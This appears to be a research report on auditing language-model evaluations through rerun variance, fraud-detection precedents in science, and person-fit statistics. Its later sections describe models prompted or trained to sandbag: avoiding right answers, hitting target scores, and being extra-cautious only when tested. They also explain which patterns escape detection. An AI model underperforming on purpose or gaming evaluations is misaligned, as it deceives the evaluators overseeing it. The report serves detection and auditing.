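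The responses became more similar in meaning, but their wording stayed varied, so comparing exact texts would not reveal this loss of diversity. On GSM8K, 16 responses from the finished models contained the equivalent of only 1.3 distinct answers.

Less diversity doesn't always mean less rerun variance. On a pass/fail test, two different correct answers get the same score, so variance falls only if the model's mistakes become rarer or more consistent. Karouzos and colleagues found that when they looked only at correct answers, 83% of the drop in diversity remained on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 38% remained on MBPP, a programming test. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that a fall in entropy, a measure of how spread out the token probabilities are, may reflect fewer errors, less redundant wording or the loss of alternative solutions.

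Several studies measured pass probabilities directly. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked a small model's pass rates on the GSM8K problems it was training on. Two standard methods pushed the rates towards 0 or 1, which lowers rerun variance, while the paper's own method kept them spread out. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) drew 256 responses per question from models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and found a similar change on test questions. After training, success rates mostly held steady or rose where they were already high, while many questions that the models had rarely solved were never solved.

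Early in training, variance can rise instead. In *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), problems the model solved one to six times out of eight gained 16 to 18 points by the next time training returned to them, while problems at the two ends of the range gained 5 points or less. A 17-point gain that takes a problem from 25% to 42% raises its variance from 0.19 to 0.24, but one that takes a problem from 75% to 92% lowers its variance from 0.19 to 0.07.

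This may explain why the RL-Zero models kept so much diversity. They solved only 49% to 61% of GSM8K problems with greedy decoding, but 94% to 97% at least once in 16 attempts, so their success rates on many problems were still far from 0% or 100%. Longer training might move more of these rates closer to 0% or 100%. *STARE* (2026) notes that a model's responses to the same prompt tend to become more alike over many training steps, and that a higher sampling temperature only delays this.

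An auditor with access to intermediate checkpoints can run the test on each one. If flips become rarer after the same training stage in related models, that stage is a likely cause. Concealment would still be possible, since a model could have learned it during that stage.

### Memorised items and similar texts

If a model has memorised the answer to an item, it will give that answer in every run. Karouzos and colleagues searched Olmo's post-training data for 13-token sequences that also occurred in their test items. Six of the 15 tasks overlapped with the training data by 7% to 30%. Diversity fell in much the same way on the other nine, so overlap can't be the main reason it fell.

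Training on similar material may be enough to reduce variation. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that entropy fell faster on prompts from the training domain than on others. Few developers publish their training data, so an outside auditor usually has to test for memorisation by rewriting items, such as by changing the numbers in a maths problem. If answers to the rewritten items switch between right and wrong across runs much more often than answers to originals of similar difficulty, memorisation is a likely explanation.

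Auditors who compare responses by meaning also need a null model for similarity. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to open-ended requests and reported strong repetition within and between models. The 50 most similar responses to a request came from about eight models on average.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the earlier paper compared these responses with responses to unrelated prompts, which naturally have little in common. They instead took pairs of responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded the earlier paper's similarity threshold of 0.8. The earlier paper's same-prompt pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. An auditor who used unrelated prompts as the baseline would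 find almost any model suspiciously repetitive.

### Model size, difficulty and length of reasoning

Hägele and colleagues asked how much of a model's error is random. For a pass/fail item with pass probability p, the failure rate 1 − p splits into two parts:

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

The squared term is the consistent part of the error, and p(1 − p) is the random part, which is also the item's contribution to rerun variance. The paper calls the random part's share of the total "error-incoherence". For a whole test, it follows that

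rerun variance = random share × failure rate / N

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, with at least 30 samples per item. The random share rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. This was partly because models reason longer on harder items, but the pattern also appeared within single items, where responses longer than the median had a higher random share than shorter ones despite similar accuracy. A larger reasoning budget slightly lowered the random share for every model except Sonnet 4.

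The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, the random share of their errors on easy general knowledge questions fell. On the hardest ones, the random share stayed the same or rose, though that trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models behaved similarly on the hardest questions, but Llama 3 models did not.

The results on reasoning length can both hold alongside those of Yang and colleagues, who found that the branching factor usually falls as a response gets longer and argue that long reasoning therefore stabilises answers. Even when the branching factor falls, small choices at each token can add up to a different answer over thousands of tokens. The random share also describes only the model's errors, so it can be high on a test where most answers are correct and stable.

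A higher random share doesn't necessarily mean that scores vary more. If rerun variance is half the binomial variance, as Wang typically found, the random share is half the score, which is 30% for a model that scores 60% and 45% for one that scores 90%. But on 200 items, the standard deviation is 2.4 points for the first model and 1.5 for the second, so a null model needs the variance itself rather than the random share. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues also changed the worked examples in the prompt between samples, so their variance on those questions includes an effect of prompt format that ordinary reruns lack.

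Two online critiques dispute the paper's wider claim that advanced AI will tend to fail incoherently rather than pursue a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the paper uses "incoherence" in a technical sense that differs from the ordinary one. The second, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, argues that the results also fit an explanation unrelated to the models tested. These objections matter less for a null model, which depends only on how much the results vary.

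### Null models from older or smaller models

A null model built on older or smaller models does not reliably carry over to newer or larger ones, and it can predict too much or too little variance. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), larger instruction-tuned models mostly wrote less diverse stories than smaller ones. But Rabanser and colleagues found a different pattern in agents when they ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two agent benchmarks. Newer models were not reliably more consistent, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest this is because larger models can solve a task in more ways. Weak models may also look consistent because they fail the same tasks every time.

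Their measure of consistency is the average of (2p̂ᵢ − 1)² over tasks, which equals 1 minus four times the average of p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ). An auditor can therefore convert it into a rerun variance. For example, a consistency of 0.7 over five runs of the 165 tasks in GAIA, one of the two benchmarks, would imply that p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) averages 0.075. With the usual correction, which multiplies this average by 5/4, the standard deviation of the score across reruns would be 2.4 points.

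On short questions and direct harmful requests, newer models probably flip less often than older ones, so a null built from older models would make honest newer models look suspicious. On long agentic tasks, newer models may vary as much or more, so the same null could hide a real shortfall in variance. Comparing run totals with item flips avoids this problem because it needs no comparison models. For claims about the flips themselves, the comparison models should also match the suspected model in generation and length of reasoning.

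### An order for the checks

The auditor can stop as soon as a check fully explains the low variance.

1. Read the settings in the log, including the temperature, the seeds and the number of answers averaged per item. Correct the null for any averaging.
2. Count the items whose result ever changes. If there are almost none, the test has no power, and the remaining checks can't fix that without different items.
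3. Compare the saved texts and response times across runs to find cached responses, reused seeds and stock refusals from a filter.
4. Compare the logged requests with the provider's bill, and ask about any missing runs or repeated requests.
5. Send 20 items ten times each with new seeds and a slightly different length limit. These 200 requests show whether the model still flips when nothing is cached, but the items should include some that flip in comparable models.
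6. Regrade the saved responses on a finer scale, which costs one grading per response.
7. Rewrite a sample of items and run both versions several times to test for memorisation.
8. Run the whole test on comparison models, and on intermediate checkpoints if the developer provides them. This is the most expensive check.

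## How missing noise has exposed fabricated data in science

Statisticians tested scientists' results for too little variation long before anyone audited language models. In two psychology cases, such tests led to university investigations, and the researchers resigned. In the oldest case, Gregor Mendel's pea experiments, the explanation is still in dispute.

### Fisher's test of Mendel's counts

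Mendel, the founder of genetics, grew around 29,000 pea plants between 1856 and 1863. His theory predicted exact ratios, such as three round seeds for every wrinkled one. In one experiment, 5,474 of 7,324 seeds were round, 19 fewer than predicted. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 37.

One close match could easily happen by chance, so Fisher (1936), in *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?*, asked whether all the matches together were too close. For each experiment he calculated a chi-squared statistic, which is the squared difference between the observed and expected counts in each category, divided by the expected count and summed over the categories. For the round and wrinkled seeds this gives 19²/5,493 + 19²/1,831, or about 0.26. The average under chance is 1 per degree of freedom. This experiment has one degree of freedom and all the experiments together have 84, so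 the total should be near 84, but Mendel's total was 41.6.

Fisher put the probability of Mendel's results fitting the expected ratios so closely at 7 in 100,000. Pires and Branco (2010), in *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy*, simulated the whole set of experiments a million times and got about 2 in 100,000, so the chi-squared approximation does not explain Fisher's low figure.

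Fisher also found that some of Mendel's counts closely matched an incorrect prediction. To learn whether a plant carried a hidden recessive trait, Mendel grew ten of its offspring and looked for the trait. Each offspring of a carrier has a 75% chance of not showing it, so the test would miss 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%, of carriers. Mendel expected 200 non-carriers among 600 plants, but with the missed carriers included, he should have counted about 222. He reported 201. A later experiment had the same flaw and a similar result. Fisher calculated that the combined counts would fall this close to the incorrect prediction by chance only about once in 444 trials.

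He concluded that "the data of most, if not all, of the experiments have been falsified". He did not accuse Mendel himself, but suggested that an assistant who knew the expected answers might have deceived him.

### Explanations for the close fit

Mendel's defenders have suggested that he stopped counting when the ratio looked right, or discarded plants he thought were contaminated. He might also have sorted doubtful seeds in favour of his theory. Fisher considered this last idea but pointed out that it doesn't explain the results of experiments that classified whole plants.

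Pires and Branco propose that Mendel repeated an experiment whenever its fit to his predicted ratios was among the worst fifth expected by chance, and reported only the better result. Under this model, about a third of simulated data sets fit as closely as Mendel's. If he had instead repeated about 45% of the experiments, chosen at random, only about 3% would fit that closely.

Pires and Branco chose the threshold of 20% to match Mendel's data, so the model's success is weaker evidence that it is right. With a threshold of 9%, which they also consider plausible, a fit this close has a probability of only 1.4%. Mendel's paper gives the model mixed support. It mentions several smaller experiments without giving their counts, but it reports both results for the one repeat it describes.

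Ellis, Hofer and colleagues (2019), in *Mendel's pea crosses*, reject Fisher's null model. They argue that two of the experiments may have used the same plants, in which case their chi-squared values are not independent and Fisher should not have added them. But leaving out both experiments would reduce the total only to about 39.5, with 82 degrees of freedom, still far too low. They also doubt that Mendel had exactly ten offspring from every plant, since some seeds would have failed to grow. But smaller families would hide more carriers and increase the discrepancy, which only larger families would reduce.

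Ellis and colleagues report that Mendel's chi-squared values add up to roughly the expected total in their version of the data. But Pires and Branco recovered Fisher's total of 41.6 from the published counts. The close fit therefore seems real, but we cannot tell from the counts alone whether someone selected or altered results.

### Sanna's standard deviations and Smeesters' averages

*Just post it* (Simonsohn, 2012) describes how the psychologist Uri Simonsohn used published averages and standard deviations to detect two cases of fabricated data. One was a 2011 paper by Lawrence Sanna and colleagues, which claimed that people behave more kindly when they are physically higher up. In one experiment, participants went up onto a stage, went down into an orchestra pit or stayed level, then poured hot sauce for someone else to eat. The three groups poured 40, 86 and 66 grams on average, but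 their standard deviations were all between 24.5 and 25.7 grams.

With 15 people in each group, a standard deviation of 25 has a standard error of about 4.6, so the three values should have differed more. Simonsohn simulated the experiment 100,000 times, drawing each group from a normal distribution with its published average and giving all three the same true standard deviation. This assumption favoured Sanna, because any difference between the true standard deviations would make such similar results even less likely. In 1.3% of the simulations, the standard deviations were as similar as the published ones. When Simonsohn combined the paper's three experiments, the probability of such similar results was 15 in 100,000.

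The other case began with a 2011 paper by Dirk Smeesters and a junior colleague. They gave 169 people instructions in a red, blue or white folder, had them write about one of four subjects, and then asked them 20 general knowledge questions. The theory predicted that six of the 12 groups would do well and six badly. The average scores ranged from 11.43 to 12.07 in the groups expected to do well and from 9.07 to 9.78 in the others.

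If six groups of about 14 people have identical true means, their averages should have a standard deviation of around 0.76. The published averages had standard deviations of 0.23 and 0.24. Only 21 of 100,000 simulations that assumed identical true means produced averages this similar.

Simonsohn had noticed the patterns before he tested them, so he looked for them again in other papers by the same researchers. Two more papers by Smeesters had excessively similar averages, and the probabilities of such similarity arising by chance were 0.011% and 0.23%. The standard deviations in an earlier paper by Sanna were so similar that the probability was below one in 58 billion.

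He also checked whether such similar standard deviations were normal in the field. Researchers who had used the same kinds of measure as Sanna reported standard deviations that varied much more. In a wider comparison, the standard deviations differed by no more than a quarter of a standard error in all 17 sets of conditions from Sanna's papers, but in only four of 39 sets from a recent issue of a psychology journal.

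### What the raw data added

Both research teams sent Simonsohn their raw data, which ruled out simple reporting errors. He repeated the simulations by drawing from the actual observations instead of a normal distribution, so the null included any unusual scores or skew. The probabilities were still only 11 in 100,000 for Sanna's paper and 18 to 30 in 100,000 for Smeesters', depending on how he drew the scores.

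The raw data also contained anomalies that were not visible in the averages. Too few people in Smeesters' groups had the same score, a pattern that only 21 of 100,000 simulations matched. This pattern was nearly unrelated to the similarity of the averages, and no simulation had both. In another study by Smeesters and colleagues, participants said how much they would pay for each of two almost identical T-shirts. People who would pay more for one should usually pay more for the other, but the correlation was −0.67. When Simonsohn ran the study himself, the correlation was +0.80.

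Smeesters told a university committee that he might have marked two questions wrongly, and that he had excluded participants who failed an attention check. Neither explains the missing noise. Marking errors add noise, and excluding careless answers reduces the spread within each group, which makes differences between the averages look larger relative to that spread.

Raw data can reveal fabrication without identifying who was responsible. *"Just Posting It" works, leads to new retraction in Psychology* (Simonsohn, 2013) describes a study in which people estimated the size of coins. The 25 estimates in one experiment and the 24 in another were the same numbers, apart from an extra 5 in the longer list. The corresponding author said that a research assistant had handled the data and sorted the estimates. Sorting changes only the order of the numbers, so it cannot explain the match. The journal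 retracted the paper.

### Förster's straight lines and Fujii's trials

In 2012, an anonymous report raised doubts about three papers by Jens Förster, another social psychologist. The Error Statistics blog post *Who ya gonna call for statistical Fraudbusting?* reprints the report's abstract and an explanation of the method. The papers contained 40 experiments, each with three groups that Förster expected to score low, medium and high. In most of them, the middle group's average was almost exactly halfway between the other two.

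The report used an F test, which measures how much better three separate averages fit the data than a straight line does, divided by the variance within the groups. It assumed that the true averages lay exactly on a line and used a lower-tail test to check whether this ratio was too small. Even if the true averages lie on a line, with 20 people per group and a standard deviation of 1 within each group, the middle average should typically miss the halfway point between the other two by about 0.27. Under the report's assumption, the combined probability of results this close to a line in the three papers was about 1 in 500 quintillion. Ten papers by other researchers in the same area did not show this unusual closeness to a line.

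In the comments on the post, Christian Hennig objected that the analysts had probably chosen the test after seeing the straight lines. A few extreme scores could also have inflated the variance within groups and made F too small. Whole-number scores could affect the probability of tiny values. These are good reasons not to trust the exact figure, but Hennig still thought the data looked suspicious.

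A Dutch research integrity board then found stronger evidence. The averages for men and for women each varied by a normal amount, but their deviations cancelled out when the board combined them. Whole-number scores cannot easily explain this, since they would affect the separate averages too. An evaluation would show the same anomaly if its run totals varied less than item flips imply. The board recommended retracting the 2012 paper, and Förster denied wrongdoing.

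John Carlisle, an anaesthetist, applied similar reasoning in 2012 to clinical trials by Yoshitaka Fujii. If a trial assigns patients to groups at random, only chance determines how far the groups differ in age or weight before treatment, so a long series of nearly perfect matches is suspicious. The null model has to account for correlations between measurements, because taller patients tend to be heavier. Carlisle later used the method to screen about 5,000 trials.

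### Does Mendel's motive excuse him?

Simonsohn (2014), in *Fake Data*, argues that the same lack of noise is much stronger evidence against the psychologists Sanna, Smeesters and Diederik Stapel than against Mendel. Stapel publicly confessed to fabricating data, and his averages were also too similar. Mendel's theory predicted exact ratios, so repeating disappointing experiments or discarding a few plants would have moved his counts towards those ratios. The psychologists needed their groups to differ, and selecting results for larger differences would not have made the remaining numbers suspiciously similar.

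The argument works best for Sanna, whose theory did not require equal standard deviations. It would also apply to Förster, who predicted the order of the three groups but not equal gaps between them. It is weaker for Smeesters because similar averages made his theory look better, which predicted that six groups would do about equally well and six about equally badly. But when Simonsohn checked what would happen if a researcher published only significant results, the averages became slightly more similar, though not enough to arouse suspicion.

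A motive for wanting close results could also lead someone to invent them, so it cannot show that Mendel was honest. It only makes the close fit less useful for telling fabrication from selection. If fabrication always produced a fit as close as Mendel's, the fit would favour fabrication over pure chance by a factor of about 14,000, because chance produces such a fit 7 times in 100,000. It would favour fabrication over Pires and Branco's model of selective repeats by a factor of only three, because that model produces such a fit a third of the time.

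Even an innocent explanation would not make Mendel's counts reliable. If he reported the better of two results, the published numbers are a biased sample of what he observed.

### Tests on data known to be fabricated

The famous cases came to light partly because their numbers looked odd, so they cannot be used to estimate how often such tests miss fabricated data or flag genuine data. Hartgerink (2020) measured both error rates in *Contributions towards understanding and building sustainable science*. He asked 39 psychology researchers to invent summary results for four experiments on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen, and compared these with genuine results from 36 laboratories that had run the same experiments. The participants knew he would test their data statistically, and the three whose data were hardest to detect as fabricated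 could win a bonus.

The table shows how many data sets each test flagged at the 1% level. The last column gives the chance that the test ranks a randomly chosen fabricated set as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the test looked for | Fabricated sets flagged (of 39) | Genuine sets flagged (of 36) | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little difference between men and women | 12 | 6 | 0.50 |
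| Variances too similar (standard deviation), one population assumed | 0 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Variances too similar (range), one population assumed | 39 | 36 | 0.54 |
| Variances too similar (standard deviation), separate populations | 9 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Variances too similar (range), separate populations | 9 | 0 | 0.83 |

The four experiments covered very different quantities, including distances and numbers of births, so there was no reason to expect the same variance in all of them. Tests based on one common population flagged either every data set or none. Allowing for separate populations removed the false alarms, but the tests still missed 30 of the 39 fabricated sets.

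In a further study, 28 researchers invented results for individual participants in the Stroop task, which measures how quickly people name the colour of a printed word. The invented standard deviations varied less than those from 21 genuine data sets, and a test based on their range separated the two groups perfectly, even though 19 of the fabricators had used random number generators. But every data set, genuine or fabricated, had a p-value below 1%, so an investigator without genuine data for comparison would have accused all 21 laboratories that produced the genuine data.

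Effects that were too large, as well as too little variation, helped reveal the fabricated data. Only three of the 28 fabricated effects fell within the genuine range.

Even an accurate test produces mostly false accusations if fabrication is rare. Hartgerink considers a test that catches every fabricated data set and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. If 2% of data sets are fabricated, only 29% of those it flags are actually fabricated. He therefore recommends using statistical tests for screening, but only alongside other evidence. He also criticises Carlisle's screening of 5,000 trials because nobody had validated the method for general use.

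### What carries over to language models

The cases against Sanna and Smeesters held up because Simonsohn used null models that favoured the researchers, and because the anomalies recurred in their other papers but not in similar work by others. The raw data then ruled out reporting errors, and Smeesters had a chance to explain the pattern but could not. Simonsohn says he was almost certain of fraud in a third case but could not pursue it without the raw data.

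Language model evaluators often have better raw data than fraud investigators because they can log every answer and rerun the test. They can also build a realistic null model from the item results and ask the developer about settings or missing runs, but a suitable comparison set is harder to find.

The analogy between fabricated data and model scores fails because the numbers are produced differently. A fabricator writes down the results, and as Fisher noted, most people underestimate how often chance produces large deviations. A model produces only answers, usually in separate requests, and the test program calculates the score. Random sampling can make those answers vary even if the model cannot predict how much variation would look natural. The fraud cases are therefore a closer guide to tables of model scores that a person has invented or edited.

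## Whether deliberate underperformance makes scores less variable

When a language model underperforms on purpose, the variance of its score between runs depends on how it picks the items to fail. Researchers have told or trained models to underperform, but they have mostly studied which answers those models give, not how much the scores vary between runs.

### How the way of failing changes the variance

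The model in the earlier 200-item example always passes 170 items, always fails 10 and passes the other 20 half the time. Its average score is 90%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Suppose it now deliberately aims for 50%. If rerun variance is half the binomial variance, a model that honestly scores 50% typically has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points.

| How the model gets down to 50% | Standard deviation between runs |
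|---|---|
| Always fails 70 of the items it knows and the 20 uncertain ones | 0 points |
| Always fails 80 of the items it knows | 1.1 points |
| Copies the pass probabilities of a typical weaker model | 2.5 points |
| Fails each item on purpose with probability 4/9, at random | 3.4 points |

Random failure gives the largest spread because the 170 items the model used to pass every time now pass in some runs and fail in others. If the model would normally pass an item with probability p, and fails on purpose with probability f, its pass probability becomes p(1 − f). The item's variance rises only if p is greater than 1/(2 − f), which is 64% in this example. The 20 uncertain items have a p of 50%, so their variance falls from 0.25 to 0.20.

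Refusals can also become more or less variable. A model that refuses every borderline request during tests, but grants half of them elsewhere, will look steadier in tests. But if a model recognises a test on only 36% of attempts, and refuses a request only on those attempts, the variance for that request is 0.23, close to the maximum of 0.25.

Unusually low or high variance can be a sign of deliberate underperformance, depending on how the model underperforms. A model that imitates a weaker one shows normal variance, and Taylor and colleagues found that scores and transcripts were not enough to detect models trained to do this.

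### Small models told to underperform

Jon-Paul Cacioli, an independent researcher, ran two studies in 2026 with analysis plans registered in advance. Both tested the same three small models (Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini) on 2,000 multiple-choice questions with ten options each. Cacioli used a system prompt to tell the models to underperform deliberately and act like a much weaker model.

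In *Below-Chance Blindness*, models were told to underperform, but none of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored below the 10% expected from guessing. The lowest score was 15.6%. Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction, although they were able to avoid right answers. When told to pick the option least likely to be correct, they scored below 10% in seven of eight cases, and once as low as 2.4%. Llama followed the instruction to underperform but did not fall below chance under either prompt.

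*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* found that Llama favoured three of the ten answer positions when told to underperform, choosing option E on 51% of questions, F on 17% and G on 12%. Cacioli measured how evenly each model used the positions with normalised entropy, which is 1 if it uses all ten equally and 0 if it uses only one. Llama's entropy fell from 0.972 under honest instructions to 0.681 under the instruction to underperform, and its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7%. The other two models' entropy hardly changed.

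Cacioli then rotated the options, so that every answer moved to a different letter. Llama still chose E about half the time. It scored 72.1% on questions whose right answer was at E, nearly twice its average when answering honestly, and 4.3% on those whose right answer was at A. The registered plan required Llama to give the same letter before and after the rotation on more than 50% of questions as proof that it tracked positions, but it did so on only 37.3%. The content of a question still influenced the answer, even though the overall preference for E, F and G barely changed.

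These results came from greedy decoding. In a check at temperature 0.7, Llama answered each question five times. On average, only 47.4% of the five answers matched the most common one, so individual answers varied a lot. But the distribution over positions again barely changed when Cacioli rotated the options, with a correlation of 0.9988.

That stable distribution doesn't imply a stable score. Suppose a model ignored the question and drew every answer at random, with the same preference for E, F and G that Llama showed. If the right answers were spread evenly over the ten positions, its rerun variance would be about three quarters of the binomial variance, compared with the typical half. Llama didn't ignore the questions, so this is only a rough guide. Cacioli ran the temperature check only with the instruction to underperform, so the check can't show whether honest answers would have been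 steadier.

Cacioli gives three reasons for caution about using position entropy as a detector:

- Only one model showed the effect, in response to one very explicit prompt.
- A model that chose wrong answers by their content would not leave this trace, so the method may work worst on the most capable models.
- Nobody knows the false-positive rate, because other stressful or adversarial prompts might also make a model favour a few positions.

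### Steering towards a target score

Underperforming by a chosen amount is harder than underperforming. According to Cacioli's second study, van der Weij and colleagues showed in *AI Sandbagging* (2024) that frontier models could do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their general performance, and that a model or its developer could influence the scores. Results like these raised the worry that a model might hold its score at a chosen level.

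More recent models control their scores poorly when given only a prompt. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, asked two frontier models to answer four-option questions at a given percentage of their ability. They also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to imitate the answers of an even smaller one. The training produced an adapter, a small set of extra weights whose strength they could adjust to reach a target score.

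| Requested share of normal score | Claude Opus 5, prompted | Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | Qwen3.5-4B with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8% | 97.6% | 90.2% |
| 80% | 98.0% | 96.8% | 72.2% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 91.6% | 55.9% |
| 40% | 22.4% | 12.8% | 35.6% |
| 20% | 1.2% | 1.2% (at a 30% request) | 23.7% |

The prompted models' scores hardly changed in response to mild requests and fell much too far in response to strong ones. A score of 1.2% is far below chance. On a four-option test, a model that ignores which answer is right must score between the share of questions with the rarest correct letter and the share with the most common one, so about a quarter here. To score 1.2%, both models had to work out the right answers and avoid them. Cacioli had suggested that larger models might do this even though the small ones did not.

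This kind of avoidance leaves little room for variance between reruns, because the model is certain to fail nearly every item. On 200 items, a score of 1.2% can have a standard deviation of at most 0.8 points, the same limit as for a score of 98.8%. An auditor would notice the low score long before the low variance. The wording of the prompt also matters. One frontier model scored 32% when told to answer as a beginner, and its errors were spread over the options.

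The adapter came much closer to its targets, but at low scores the small model took a shortcut similar to Llama's. Gan and colleagues looked at questions that the original model answered correctly and the reduced model got wrong. At the strongest settings, 97% of these wrong answers were the letter D. The same training on two Llama models led to the letter A instead. In the genuinely weaker model, no letter accounted for more than 27% of errors.

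A model that answers D almost every time gets nearly the same score on every run, roughly the share of questions whose right answer is D. If it sampled D 97% of the time regardless of the question, its rerun variance would be about 8% of the binomial variance. The milder preference in the earlier calculation gave about 76%, so a preference for D can make scores unusually steady or unusually variable, depending on its strength. If the test program reshuffled the options before every run, a model that always answered D would have a one in four chance of being right on each question, and its variance would rise to the full binomial value.

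The shortcut did not appear when the task was to write a structured call to a software tool, where there is no letter to choose by default. On that task, the reduced model's errors closely resembled those of the weaker model. Gan and colleagues found this in only one model family. They used greedy decoding for the multiple-choice questions and reported a single result for each setting, so they did not measure rerun variance.

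### How person-fit statistics work

A model that fails on purpose may also fail different questions from those a weaker model would fail. When Gan and colleagues matched the reduced model's overall score to that of the weaker model, the reduced model still solved 41% of the hardest third of the questions, compared with 15% for the weaker model, so it must have failed more of the easier ones. Person-fit statistics, which psychologists developed to find cheating and careless answers in human tests, are designed to detect patterns of this kind.

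They usually rely on item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each item from the results of many test-takers. In a common version, a model with ability θ passes item j with probability

Pⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θ − bⱼ)))

Here bⱼ is the item's difficulty, and aⱼ is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. The most widely used person-fit statistic is l_z. To calculate it, the auditor adds up ln Pⱼ for every item the model passed and ln(1 − Pⱼ) for every item it failed. This sum is the log-likelihood, which is lower for less probable patterns. The auditor then subtracts the sum's expected value at the model's ability and divides by its standard deviation.

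Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each of five easy items on a test and a 10% chance of passing each of five hard items. All three patterns in the table give a score of five out of ten.

| Easy items passed | Hard items passed | l_z |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | +1.1 |
| 4 | 1 | −1.1 |
| 3 | 2 | −3.2 |

A strongly negative value means that the model failed items it should have passed and passed items it should have failed.

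If ability were known exactly and the test were long, l_z would roughly follow a standard normal distribution, and a cutoff of −1.28 would flag 10% of honest models. In practice, the auditor estimates ability from the same answers used to calculate l_z. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) cites a proof by Snijders (2001) that the distribution is then not standard normal, although several users of the statistic had assumed it was. It is safer to calculate l_z for many models with no known concealment and set the cutoff from those values.

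### Person-fit tests on models told to be cautious

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a study by two independent researchers and two from the UK AI Security Institute, used this method. It collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and tested for sandbagging on 196 harmful requests from one of those benchmarks, HarmBench. The cutoff was −0.87, the 10th percentile among 171 models with no known concealment, so the false-positive rate was 10% by design.

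In this study, sandbagging meant extra caution, induced by a system prompt stating that the model was being evaluated and should behave as cautiously as possible. Some prompts required this caution on every request, some only in the category of harm where the model was weakest (targeted), and some only on requests that contained a trigger phrase (triggered).

| Where the model was extra cautious | Runs flagged by l_z | Detection rate |
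|---|---|---|
| Its weakest category only (targeted) | 28 of 31 | 90% |
| Requests with a trigger phrase (triggered) | 29 of 30 | 97% |
| Every request (uniform) | 11 of 31 | 35% |

The person-fit test missed most runs with uniform caution because a model that refuses more of everything looks like an ordinary strict model. It flagged seven of ten of these runs when the prompt offered an incentive, but only four of 21 with the other two wordings.

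A second test compared the model's estimated ability on 40 items with an earlier estimate for the same model. On these benchmarks, "ability" means the tendency to respond safely, and uniform caution raised it a lot. This test flagged 84% of the uniform runs, and the two tests together caught 94% to 97% of runs of each type. The second test works only if the auditor has an earlier estimate from when the model was behaving normally. If a flag from either test counts, the combined false-positive rate must be at least 10%.

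With 28 detections in 31 runs, the detection rate has a 95% Wilson interval of 75% to 97%, and the true uncertainty is larger if the same few models were tested with each wording. According to the study, models trained to sandbag may also be harder to detect than models prompted to do so.

The false-positive rate may not carry over either. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025), a study of medical benchmarks, found that weak models were much more likely than others to have improbable patterns, with no suggestion that they were hiding anything. A model that hides a capability also scores low, and among low-scoring models, a cutoff based on models of all abilities would flag too many honest ones.

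### Patterns that are too regular

The tests above detect improbable patterns, which give low values of l_z, but excess regularity gives high values. With 100 items like those in the example, an honest model should have about ten surprises (failures on easy items or passes on hard ones). A model with no surprises would have an l_z of +3.3, so the cutoff of −0.87 would not flag it.

Psychologists who use Rasch models, in which all items have the same discrimination, call this "overfit". They measure it with infit, which is the sum of the squared differences between actual and expected responses, divided by the sum the model predicts. An infit of 1 is normal, and lower values indicate overfit. If each of 100 answers has a 10% chance of being a surprise, and only five are surprises instead of the expected ten, infit is about 0.56.

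Overfit can be common in language models that are not hiding their ability. In *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, Song and Hong (2026) had gpt-oss-120b answer 14 survey questions about digital skills in the role of 1,300 different Koreans. They compared the answers with a Rasch model based on 6,245 real adults. Infit was between 0.45 and 0.68 on 12 of the 14 questions, below the usual overfit threshold of 0.70.

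They also had 200 of these personas answer three times. Even at temperature 1.0, the variance between a persona's repeated answers was about a third of what the human-based model implied. The human respondents answered only once, so this doesn't show that the language model was steadier than people would be. The Rasch model describes how much people with the same overall skill differ on a question, and part of that difference would remain if each person answered again. A binomial null overstates rerun variance for a similar reason.

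Song and Hong conclude that low infit shows a mismatch with the human data but does not detect artificial answers. Infit also depends on which answers the Rasch model is fitted to. When they fitted it to the language model's own answers, the same regularity appeared as a wider spread of item difficulties instead of low infit. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) points out a simpler possible cause of overfit: responses can be too predictable because the items are not independent.

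The person-fit statistic l_z compares one set of answers with the difficulty of the items for other models, so even a very high l_z would not show that scores vary too little between runs. A model that gives identical answers in every run has no rerun variance, but if its strengths are unusual, its l_z will be very low every time. An auditor who suspects that runs are too similar still has to repeat the test.

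### No measured detection rate for low variance

No published study appears to have measured how often low rerun variance identifies a model that is underperforming on purpose. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* comes closest to a full evaluation of a detector, but it took one response per request at temperature zero. It also repeated some tests on 16 models as served by their providers, to check whether a provider had swapped one model for another. Between repeats, the typical model's result changed on 2.8% of items with one benchmark's grader and 25% with another's. The models in these repeats were under normal instructions, so the results don't show whether sandbagging makes scores steadier.

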